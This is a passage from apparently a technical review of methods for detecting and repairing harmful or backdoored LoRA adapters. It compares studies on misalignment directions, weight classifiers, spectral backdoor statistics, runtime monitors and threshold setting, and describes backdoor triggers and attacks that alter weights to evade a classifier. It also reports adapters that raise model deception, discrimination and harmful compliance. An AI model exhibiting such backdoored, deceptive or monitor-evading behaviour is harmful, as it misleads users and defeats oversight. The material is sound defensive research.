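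Drake and Eberstadt found much less sharing. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated differences look similar. To correct for this, they also whitened the space, rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest whitened cosine between subjects was 0.27, for code and medicine, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates can't explain the low values.

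Nadaf's index covers the whole shift caused by each adapter, while Drake and Eberstadt isolated what separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They also used a larger model, and all their directions except the one for code came from full fine-tuning. Both results can be correct, but 0.90 is too optimistic an estimate of how well one direction would represent every kind of misalignment.

The format of the training data seems to matter more than its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports high cosines among models trained on advice or general chat, but low and sometimes negative ones between those models and models trained on data in code format. Projecting out the direction from an insecure-code model even increased misalignment in another model with the same base. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found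 a similar pattern in behaviour. They trained models on misaligned examples from three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread readily to other subjects but was usually strongest on the task used in training. Nadaf's three adapters all give advice, which is where these results would predict the most agreement.

There is less evidence about the weights themselves. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that training on different narrow tasks updates overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. Some overlap is expected even without a special structure for misalignment. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) considers adapters trained separately on the same data and base model. They start with the same loss gradient g, and in a simplified model of early training, every run moves partly along −g. The average update is therefore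 nonzero, and the average inner product between two independent updates is positive because it equals the squared length of that average. The argument covers only the start of training on a shared task and doesn't guarantee that finished adapters overlap. Still, it suggests that harmless adapters trained on similar data would overlap too, so a screener should treat a direction shared by two harmful adapters as a sign of harm only if they overlap more than harmless ones do.

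### Equal rates, different behaviour

Two adapters with the same misalignment rate may have learned different things. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 rank-32 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours separately: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and excludes items that match the subject of the fine-tuning data.

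For each behaviour, they express the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

Here r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% after, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. Dividing by the largest possible increase makes changes comparable across behaviours, but it can make a moderate increase look large where the starting rate is high. Deception started at 46–70%, which helps explain why it showed the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets.

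The misalignment rate on the usual eight questions was a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change, and its rank correlation with the average of the eight behaviour shifts was 0.84. It was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of adapters with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two differed most was 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18, and training on misaligned maths answers gave a rate of zero but shifted deception by 0.31. Exact ties are most likely at zero, so many of the tied pairs are probably adapters that the standard test would pass.

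The shift also depended on the base model, averaging 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B after the same training procedure. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on capability tests. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen's architecture explains its small shift, because their adapters modified attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and did not change its other mixing mechanism. Each combination had only one training run, so the ranking of individual adapters could change with another random seed.

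These results make it unlikely that one harmful direction could represent all eight behaviours. A direction derived from reckless advice might detect adapters that recommend dangerous actions but miss those that mainly deceive or discriminate. Domingues and colleagues compared behaviour, not weights, so this remains to be tested.

### Scoring weights against a persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt come closest to testing an overlap score for this kind of harm. They projected weight updates for Qwen2.5-32B onto their persona direction and divided the result by what a random direction would give. For the chat model, adapters trained on insecure code scored 3.7 times chance, compared with 1.7 for adapters trained on secure versions of the same code. Full fine-tuning scored about 1.4 on either dataset. Comparing against secure-code adapters is a better control than comparing against random directions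 alone. However, the persona direction came from misaligned adapters trained on the same insecure code, which gave it an advantage it would not have on an unfamiliar dataset.

The signal is also small in absolute terms. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so one random direction captures about 0.02% of an update's squared norm. A score of 3.7 times chance means a share of about 0.07% if the score is a ratio of squared norms, or 0.26% if it is a ratio of lengths. Nadaf found that the persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change in the published adapters, and that writing directions taken from the activation subspace overlapped with the direction of misalignment in weight space at roughly chance level. The "write core" built from the adapters' own updates showed a concentration of roughly a hundredfold. But Nadaf did not build a similar core from harmless adapters, so it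 isn't clear how much of that concentration any fine-tune of this model would show.

Using a gradient as the reference direction would not necessarily help. Nadaf computed the direction in weight space that most increases the preference for misaligned answers and compared it with the first training step on several datasets. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat. Both were thousands of times higher than for a random direction, so a test that flags any cosine above chance would flag the harmless chat, and ranking the datasets by cosine would place it above the insecure code.

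Movement back towards the base model was no more selective. Drake and Eberstadt compared the change in each fine-tuned chat model's activations with the difference between the chat and base models. The cosine was between −0.75 and −0.80 for both secure and insecure code, with adapters and with full fine-tuning. They trained on plain text without the usual chat format, which may have caused some of this drift. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a negative cosine with V as a sign of misalignment, although V is computed from weights and this test used activations.

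A persona direction is therefore worth including among a screener's references, but a low score on it doesn't show that an adapter is safe. Adding more directions, such as ones for advice, code and deception, would cover more kinds of harm. Scoring them separately would be better than merging them into one subspace, because ten directions together capture about 0.2% of a random update's squared norm, which is as large as the signal Drake and Eberstadt found along a single direction.

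## Calibrating on known adapters and setting a threshold

Fixed safety and persona directions give weak signals, so some researchers train a classifier instead. They make harmless and harmful adapters for the same base model and fit the classifier to features of the adapters' weights. The classifier can combine small differences from many layers, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which direction matters. *W2T* gives some reason to expect this to work, because simple classifiers in that study recovered properties of an adapter's training data, such as facial features in a set of photographs, from its weights alone. However, a classifier may learn to recognise the training recipe instead of the harmful behaviour.

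### A controlled test with 38 adapters

Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each of which changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. Most of the training data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired answers in which people marked the answer they preferred in each pair.

| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised training on the preferred answers |
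| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) towards the more harmful answer |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO towards the less helpful answer |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Steering vectors against refusal, written straight into the weights |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | The same method, aimed at flattery |
| Earlier pilot | 4 | DPO; left out of the main analyses |

For each of the 56 updates in an adapter, he computed three kinds of features: measures of the update's size, such as its Frobenius norm; measures of how evenly it spreads over its singular directions; and cosines between its leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. In the fitted classifier, the coefficients for the cosines were about 10 times as large as those for spread and 30 times as large as those for size. The classifier therefore still depends on reference directions, but they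 come from known healthy adapters instead of a theory of refusal.

Paul reports his results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. The classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00 and made no mistakes on 11 test adapters. It also reached 1.00 in all six comparisons between pairs of groups.

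These test sets have only two to five adapters per group. The hardest comparison, between the two DPO groups, had five test adapters, presumably three of one kind and two of the other. Random scores would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten. Paul also infers from this comparison that value updates reveal the training objective and query updates do not, because the AUC was 0.83 with value features alone and 0.50 with query features alone. But a three-two split gives only six pairs to compare, so an AUC of 0.83 means that one pair was in the wrong order.

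A larger sample would not fix the other problem. Every healthy adapter came from supervised training and every DPO adapter was trained on inverted preferences, so a classifier that only recognised DPO would separate these groups perfectly. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this problem and suggests that the objective leaves a trace in the weights. But neither group is harmless, so the study does not test whether the classifier would pass an ordinary DPO adapter. Training a few DPO adapters on the preferences in their original order would have settled the question.

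### From weights to harmful compliance

Paul then gave the models the same 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and used Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, to judge the answers. Models with the inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of the instructions on average, compared with 11.2% for those with healthy adapters. Compliance rose with the number of training steps and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

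Across 24 adapters, the classifier's estimated probability of drift had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. This correlation mostly reflects which group an adapter belonged to, because the healthy adapters all had probabilities near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999. The inverted-helpfulness adapters also scored near 0.999, yet they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful instructions. An operator screening for harmful compliance would count most of them as false alarms, although they may well be worse in ways this test doesn't measure.

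Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the plain Frobenius norm ranked the adapters by harmful compliance almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.99. Both quantities grow with the number of training steps, and these adapters shared all other settings, so the norm may have simply reflected the number of steps. That relationship would not carry over to adapters trained at different learning rates. In Paul's pilot, the norm and the measures of spread, averaged over the whole adapter, were within 4% of the healthy averages after 600 steps, even though behaviour had changed most by then. The pattern across layers still separated the groups, which is a reason to keep a score for each matrix.

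### A cosine between mismatched coordinates

As noted earlier, Paul's near-zero cosine compares activation probes with output directions that don't lie in the residual stream. The value update's output directions also seem to have a different dimension from the probes. Paul gives the total size of an adapter's full updates as about 352 million entries, which fits 28 layers with a 3,072 by 3,072 query update and a 1,024 by 3,072 value update. With those sizes, an output direction of the value update has 1,024 entries and a probe direction has 3,072, so their cosine is undefined without an extra mapping, which Paul doesn't describe.

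A query update's output directions have 3,072 entries, but those entries belong to the attention heads. Two random directions in that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014, and Paul reports a mean of 0.015. His maximum of 0.098 is somewhat higher than the maximum of about 0.07 that several thousand random comparisons would typically produce. But because the coordinates don't match, neither a high nor a low value would have a clear meaning.

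A better test would use the input sides of both updates, or follow the value update through the attention output matrix and compare the result with probes from later layers, where the change would appear.

Monitors based on weights and monitors based on activations may have different blind spots. The better evidence for this comes from image adapters, where combining the two kinds of features gave better results than using either alone. Paul concludes that the monitors are unlikely to share blind spots because their directions are nearly perpendicular, but comparing the directions can't support that conclusion.

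### When the ranking reverses

Paul's classifier failed completely on the steering adapters (an AUC of 0.00). He suggests this is because DPO spreads a change over many singular directions, whereas his steering method produces an update dominated by one. A classifier trained on the DPO pattern would then label the steering adapters as healthy.

However, none of the steering adapters could produce coherent text. Llama Guard labelled 99.4% of their answers unsafe because it misclassified repeated tokens as harmful content, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 answers harmful. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier missed a working attack, and the reversal might occur only in broken adapters.

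Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, found the same reversal with adapters that worked. They built a benchmark of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network on the weight updates. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, the network classified at least 99% of adapters correctly for three close variants of LoRA. On AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000, which means it scored virtually every harmless adapter as more likely to be backdoored than the backdoored ones. The AdaLoRA weight updates still contained the information needed to tell the two apart, because a network trained on them classified all the AdaLoRA adapters correctly.

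Changing the attack caused a milder failure. Sun and colleagues trained the network on backdoors triggered by an inserted sentence and tested it on backdoors triggered by a writing style. The AUC was 0.965, but only 64% of the decisions were correct, because the ranking was still good but the threshold was in the wrong place. A few labelled examples of the new attack could correct the threshold, whereas moving the threshold cannot fix an AUC of zero. Training on three kinds of attack gave 90–95% accuracy on the fourth.

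Rank mattered less, since a network trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at every rank from 8 to 2,048. Someone building a screener would probably gain more from covering several training methods and attacks than from covering every rank, at least if the classifier takes the full update as input.

An uploader who can query or copy the classifier can also alter the weights until the adapter passes. When Sun and colleagues tested this, one setting evaded detection 87% of the time, but the backdoor went from working in nearly all cases to working in 57%. A gentler setting evaded detection 34% of the time and left the backdoor working in 94% of cases. Operators who publish their method should therefore keep the fitted classifier and the exact threshold private.

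### Spectral statistics for backdoors

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a much simpler classifier, based on five statistics for each attention update in one layer. The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the update's size. The largest singular value's share of the total and the entropy of the singular values measure how concentrated the update is. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. They reason that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, and so should need only a few strong directions.

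For each of three base models, the classifier was fitted on 400 harmless adapters from eight datasets and 100 backdoored ones. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The classifier made no test errors on any model, but the useful statistics differed between models. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.979 on Llama, while the best single statistic on Qwen or Gemma had an AUC only a little above 0.82. The two measures of size never exceeded 0.66.

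Separability also depended on the layer. A combined measure of it, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. The adapters in the main experiment seem to change only layer 21, which makes the signal much easier to locate than in an adapter like Paul's, which updates every layer. Anyone using the method on ordinary adapters would have to find the informative layers again.

Zero false alarms among 50 harmless adapters also doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%, at which a test of this size would still produce none one time in twenty. The test adapters were trained on four of the same datasets as the calibration adapters, so even that limit applies only to adapters trained on similar data.

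### The leading direction in image adapters

The most thorough calibration so far is *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a UK AI Security Institute study of image generators by Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026). They looked for a way to detect adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. Running a suspect adapter to see what it generates may itself be illegal, so moderators can safely examine only its weights. As a stand-in for harmful adapters, which they did not train, the researchers trained adapters on ordinary synthetic faces of adults, youths and children, and tested whether a classifier could tell the age group from the weights.

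The classifier's features are the leading left singular vectors of the updates to the cross-attention matrices, which bring information from the text prompt into the image. If an adapter has learned one subject, its update is roughly a single output direction times a single input cue, and the leading left vector recovers the output direction whatever the update's size. On 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering seven kinds of subject, the classifier reached an average AUC of 0.976. Separating the three age groups gave 0.993. In a direct comparison on the seven kinds of subject, the left vector scored 0.979 and the right vector 0.822.

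Africa and colleagues controlled for training recipes better than the studies of language models did. They randomly varied rank, learning rate, optimiser and captions between adapters, then tried to recover the rank, learning rate and optimiser from the same features. The results were near chance, so the classifier could hardly have separated the subjects by their training settings.

The age classifier raised no false alarms on 627 adapters trained on unrelated material such as birds, scenes and objects, counting any age label with a probability above 0.7 as a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate on such material is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.5%. Anomaly detection without labels didn't work as a substitute, because it picked out adapters trained on textures but did no better than chance on age.

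Transfer between data sources was weaker. A classifier that learned to recognise birds from one collection scored 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from another, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. Hiding the age group behind a trigger word lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.83. Each base model needed its own classifier. The largest limitation is that the tests used a proxy for the target, and none of the adapters contained sexual content.

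It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. An image adapter for one subject adds something fairly specific to the output, whereas a language model that complies with harmful requests can produce almost any text. In a merged adapter, the leading direction may also come from a harmless component that is stronger than the harmful one. Using the top three directions instead of one raised the AUC slightly, to 0.985, and would be a sensible precaution.

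On 860 of the image adapters, the weight features alone gave an AUC of 0.975, and activation features from running the model on random noise gave 0.986. Combining the two sets gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each set contained some information that the other lacked.

### Directions taken from the adapter itself

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the directions to monitor from the fine-tuned model being inspected, so they need no labelled adapters. They subtract the base weights and keep the 20 leading output directions of each attention output and down matrix. Then they run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosines between its activations and each direction. The monitor then flags any input that produces a cosine outside that range.

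In four of five LoRA models with backdoors, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer, with false alarms on at most 0.42% of ordinary inputs. In the fifth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were so common in the calibration conversations that they widened the normal range. When they repeated the training with rare trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered conversations before the answer, up from 27%, but only 70% by the end of the answer, up from 67%, so common words explain only part of the failure. For models trained to forget a topic, the monitor detected between 36% and 95% of questions about it.

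Their false-alarm bound assumes that n − 1 calibration inputs and one new input come from the same source. Each is then equally likely to have the highest cosine with a given direction, so the new one exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the previous minimum with the same probability. Across t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. In a 32-layer model with the last three layers left out, as they recommend, t is 1,160, so 45,000 inputs give a bound of about 5%. The measured rates were far lower, presumably because the same unusual inputs fall outside the range on many directions.

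This method flags inputs rather than adapters, and it requires running the model. It also finds no directions in an adapter that leaves both writing matrices unchanged, and Zhong and Raghunathan say it is not robust against an informed attacker. It fits naturally after an upload screen, as a safeguard for adapters that still look suspicious.

### Choosing the harmless reference group

Projection scores need calibration adapters too, because even Drake and Eberstadt's secure-code adapters scored above chance along a persona direction. Harmless training can also shift activations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models along seven directions during LoRA training. On three held-out datasets, their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. On a fourth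 dataset, a matched harmless run also moved the model substantially, and only the pattern across the seven directions distinguished it from the dangerous run.

The reference group should therefore consist of harmless adapters that resemble the candidate in four respects:

- **Base model.** Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the model family affected their statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did.
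- **Rank.** Some features depend on rank by construction. The largest singular value's share of the total can't fall below 1/8 at rank 8 or 1/32 at rank 32.
- **Target matrices.** An adapter confined to query and value matrices has to achieve its effect through fewer updates, which may be larger as a result.
- **Training method.** A classifier or threshold fitted to one method can fail or even reverse on another.

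Within those limits, the group should cover varied subjects, answer formats and training lengths. It should include adapters trained on harmless data that resembles the harmful kind, such as secure code, good medical advice and ordinary preference data. Each adapter has to pass a behavioural test before it joins the group, because training on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals.

An adapter's rank and target matrices can usually be read from its file. In a survey of 63,288 public image adapters by Africa and colleagues, 47% of those with a readable rank had rank 16, and the rest ranged from 2 or less to above 64. About a fifth changed no attention matrices. Only 21% had detailed training records, so the training method will often be unknown, and an uploader can misstate it. Paul proposes one classifier per known method, with a general anomaly detector for everything else. If a candidate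 resembles none of the reference groups, the operator should record it as "not screened" and send it for behavioural testing.

### Standardising the scores and setting the threshold

The screener first computes the overlap score of every matrix in every reference adapter, using the formulas given earlier. For each matrix, the mean m and standard deviation s of these scores describe what is normal there. A candidate's score x then becomes

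z = (x − m)/s

A score of 0.05 gives z = 3 in a matrix where harmless adapters average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only z = 0.5 in one where they average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Unsigned overlap scores often have a long upper tail, so taking logarithms before computing z may help.

The screener then combines the matrices' z scores into one number per adapter, such as the highest or the average. Applying a fixed cutoff to each matrix would raise too many false alarms. If a harmless adapter had 64 independent, normally distributed scores, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one exceeding 3. Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the screener should set the cutoff on the combined number, using harmless adapters that weren't used to estimate m and s.

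The argument behind Zhong and Raghunathan's bound can be used to set the cutoff directly. If the cutoff is the k-th highest score among n harmless calibration adapters, a new harmless adapter from the same population will exceed it with probability k/(n + 1). With 199 adapters, the fourth-highest score gives an expected false-alarm rate of 2%. The actual rate for any one set of 199 will typically differ from this by about a percentage point, and measuring it requires a third set of adapters. Adapters trained on the same dataset with different random seeds are near-copies, so they should all go in the same set. Otherwise the measured rate will be too low for adapters trained on unfamiliar data.

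The screener can then measure what fraction of harmful adapters the chosen cutoff detects. The screener should hold out one attack or training method at a time, as Sun and colleagues did, and report the worst result along with the average.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set their threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the harmless and backdoored validation scores if the two sets don't overlap. Otherwise, they choose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This second rule suits a test set with equal numbers of each kind but not a hub where harmful adapters are rare. If 50 adapters in 10,000 are harmful, raising the detection rate by one percentage point catches an average of half an adapter more, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point flags about 100 more harmless adapters.

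### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, of which 50 (0.5%) are harmful, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The screen flags about 47 of the harmful adapters and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five is correct. This result depends heavily on how common harmful adapters are, and no survey cited here measures that for language models.

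| Harmful share of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 47 | 199 | 19% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 200 | 2% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising detection. If 0.5% of adapters are harmful, perfect detection would add two or three correct flags and leave all 199 false ones. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% would leave about 20, and most flags would then be correct even if detection fell to 80%. But an expected rate of 0.2% requires at least 499 held-out harmless adapters, with the cutoff set at their highest score. No published language-model test comes close to establishing a rate that low. The 5.8% limit for the spectral backdoor detector would allow 577 false flags.

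### What a flag should trigger

Because four in five flags are likely to be wrong, the hub should run a second check on a flagged adapter before removing it or accusing its maker. In the meantime, it can hold the upload or label it as under review. Testing 246 flagged adapters on 330 harmful prompts each takes about 81,000 answers, compared with 3.3 million for all 10,000 adapters.

The reviewer should first confirm the base model, the scaling and the reference group, because an error in any of these can produce an abnormal score. The reviewer can then choose tests based on the matrices and directions with the highest z, using harmful requests if the score is high along a refusal direction and open questions on everyday subjects if it is high along a persona direction. The wrong test can make an altered adapter look almost normal, as Paul's inverted-helpfulness adapters show. His steering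 adapters show why the reviewer should also check that answers are coherent before counting them as unsafe.

A normal result on those prompts doesn't rule out a hidden trigger. To look for one, the reviewer can run the adapter on a large set of real conversations and read those that produce the most extreme activations along the adapter's own leading directions, as Zhong and Raghunathan did when auditing public models. This finds a trigger only if some conversation contains it. If the attack uses a fixed response, the reviewer may be able to find that response in the weights instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction of one Llama update into vocabulary tokens. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a token from the attacker's word "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it rarely reached the top 20.

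If a second check had the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues report, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 47 harmful adapters and 4 harmless ones would fail both. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a harmless adapter that changes the model a lot could fail both checks. Adapters that fail both are candidates for rejection or repair.

The operator also has to monitor what the screen misses. In this example, only two or three of the 9,754 adapters that pass are harmful, so testing a random sample of a few hundred would probably find none. Periodically adding known harmful adapters to the queue gives a better estimate of the detection rate. A sudden change in the share of flagged uploads is a reason to recalibrate, because a new training method may have become popular.

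## Projecting, pruning or merging a flagged adapter

An operator who wants to keep what a flagged adapter has learned can edit its weights instead of rejecting it. Four published methods do this, all using the alignment difference V as their reference. Safe LoRA projects a suspect update, SPLoRA (Safe Pruning LoRA) deletes it, SafeMERGE blends it with an update trained for safety, and CSULoRA shrinks the parts that lie outside V's main directions. All four assume that distance from V indicates danger, which the results of Ponkshe and colleagues contradict.

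These papers mostly use "layer" to mean a single adapted matrix, so an adapter that changes the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B has 64 "layers", which we call matrices below.

### Projecting the update

If the cosine between an update ΔW and its projection CΔW is below a threshold τ, Hsu and colleagues replace ΔW with CΔW, using the matrix C described earlier. An operator can also choose in advance how many updates to project and take those with the lowest cosines. The edited adapter keeps its rank and file format because multiplying B by C gives the same result as multiplying the whole update by C.

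The Safe LoRA experiments used rank-8 adapters trained on three datasets: the 100 harmful examples of PureBad, those same 100 examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, and Alpaca. An attack counts as successful if the answer to a harmful instruction contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Utility is the MT-Bench score out of 10 or, for summaries, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each cell below gives results for the untuned chat model, the plain adapter and the adapter after Safe LoRA, in that order.

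| Model and training data | Attack success | Harmfulness (1–5) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | 3.0% → 95.8% → 3.0% | 1.06 → 4.66 → 1.06 | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful only | 7.3% → 94.9% → 6.4% | 1.10 → 4.64 → 1.10 | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixed summaries | 3.0% → 45.5% → 8.8% | 1.06 → 2.63 → 1.30 | 34.0% → 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed summaries | 6.4% → 20.6% → 10.3% | 1.10 → 1.65 → 1.27 | 28.7% → 49.4% → 49.0% |
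| Gemma, mixed summaries | 2.1% → 93.3% → 32.4% | 1.03 → 3.80 → 2.21 | 32.4% → 50.0% → 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% → 86.7% → 6.7% | 1.06 → 2.25 → 1.09 | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 |

The results on purely harmful data are the least informative, although they look the most impressive. When Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix, all of Llama-2's scores returned almost exactly to those of the untuned model, which deleting the adapter would also have achieved. On Llama-3, the harmful adapter happened to raise the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and projection removed that gain. After full fine-tuning on the same data, projection followed the Llama-2 pattern, lowering attack success from 95.5% to 3.0% and raising MT-Bench from 4.33 to 6.40. An operator has no reason to repair an adapter trained only on harmful data, since the best possible outcome is the chat model they already have.

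The mixed data is a better test, because erasing the adapter would have lowered Llama-2's summary score from about 50% to 34%. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA projected 7 of the 64 matrices. The summary score fell by less than one point, and attack success dropped to 8.8%, slightly below the 9.7% for an adapter trained on summaries alone. Projecting the same number of matrices in that harmless adapter did not reduce its summary score.

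For Llama-3, Hsu and colleagues projected about 35% of the matrices. They attribute the higher share to Llama-3's weaker alignment, but the two untuned models had nearly the same harmfulness scores. The cosine also depends on how V's singular values are distributed, as explained earlier, so the same threshold can select very different numbers of matrices in different models. Gemma was harder to repair, with almost a third of attacks still succeeding after projection, and its summary score fell 3.5 points.

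In another series on Llama-2, they raised the harmful share of the training data to 30% and then 50%. At 30%, projecting 18 matrices reduced attack success from 66.7% to 8.8%. At 50%, projecting 34 matrices reduced it from 80.9% to 10.3%. The summary scores stayed close to 50%, so summarising apparently survives changes to more than half of the matrices. Individual results also seem to vary a lot, because the unprojected adapter with 10% harmful data had an attack success rate of 18.2% in this series, compared with 45.5% for a similar mixture in the main experiment.

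On Alpaca, the plain adapter had an attack success rate of 86.7% but a harmfulness score of only 2.25, probably because many of its answers contained no refusal phrase but weren't very harmful. That would make the graded harmfulness score the more reliable measure. The comparison with SafeInstr, a rival defence that adds safety examples to the training data, is also uneven on this dataset. SafeInstr reduced attack success only to 80%, but Hsu and colleagues gave it about ten safety examples among some 50,000 records. On the smaller summary dataset, the same number of examples brought Llama-2's attack success down to 10.3%, close to Safe LoRA's result.

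### Deleting the update

Ao and colleagues delete suspect updates completely, which restores the original chat weights in those matrices. Their method, SPLoRA, ranks the matrices by the standardised distance described earlier and deletes the updates to the ten with the largest distances. Their adapters change 128 matrices in Llama-2-7B, so this removes about 8% of the updates.

They also tested SRLoRA, a variant that selects the same matrices but replaces each update with its projection. For Safe LoRA, they projected the ten matrices with the lowest cosines. The table gives attack success followed by ROUGE-1 for adapters trained on dialogue summaries mixed with PureBad.

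| Model | Plain adapter | Safe LoRA | SRLoRA (project) | SPLoRA (delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.3% / 31.0 | 8.6% / 29.2 | 6.7% / 31.1 | 6.9% / 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.5% / 30.9 | 9.4% / 29.3 | 6.2% / 30.5 | 5.7% / 31.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% / 35.4 | 9.4% / 36.0 | 9.1% / 36.9 | 8.9% / 37.8 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.5% / 32.6 | 33.6% / 33.7 | 29.7% / 33.3 | 25.6% / 34.3 |

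Deleting updates and projecting them gave similar results in the same matrices. SPLoRA, which deletes them, had the higher ROUGE score in three of the four models, which suggests that the part of an update that survives projection carries little useful content. SRLoRA, which projects them, had the lower GPT-4 harmfulness grade in three of the four, by about 0.1 to 0.2 points, so projection may have a small advantage in safety.

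SPLoRA's lead over Safe LoRA is modest except on Gemma. Safe LoRA picked matrices mainly from the first and last layers, while SPLoRA's distance measure picked them from all depths. Ao and colleagues think this explains the difference. But the distance also grows with the size of the update, so SPLoRA may simply remove the adapter's biggest changes.

Deleting more matrices didn't make Llama-2 safer. Attack success was 7.9% after deleting five, 6.9% after ten, 7.6% after 15 and 8.6% after 20. If safety depended only on how much of the adapter remained, attack success should have kept falling. The differences are too small to rule this out, and the table has no error bars. Elsewhere, the paper lists a harmfulness score of 0.79 after training on Alpaca, which must be a mistake because the scale runs from 1 to 5.

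### Merging with a safety-trained update

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's cosine test but has a different remedy. For each flagged matrix, Djuhera and colleagues compute

ΔW_merged = wΔW_task + (1 − w)ΔW_safe

where ΔW_safe comes from the safety-trained adapter described earlier, and w is usually between 0.6 and 0.9. (The paper calls this weight α, which here means the adapter's scaling constant.) The operator has to train the safety adapter once per chat model and can then reuse it for every repair. Two rank-8 updates can add up to an update of rank 16, so the merged adapter may need a larger file.

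Their training data contained nothing harmful, so the experiments are closer to the case of a well-meaning customer. The table lists accuracy on GSM8K, the training task, followed by the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm.

| Model | Untuned | Plain adapter | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 26.2% / 10.2% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.9% / 15.1% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
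| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 78.1% / 19.4% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

Safe LoRA reversed more than three quarters of the increase in unsafe answers on the two Llama models, but less than half on the two Qwen models. SafeMERGE did better on all four, and on three of them the merged model gave fewer unsafe answers than the untuned chat model. Shrinking an adapter would not be expected to achieve this, because it only moves the model back towards its starting point, so the extra safety presumably comes from the safety training data. The pattern was similar on a medical question-answering task and three telecoms datasets.

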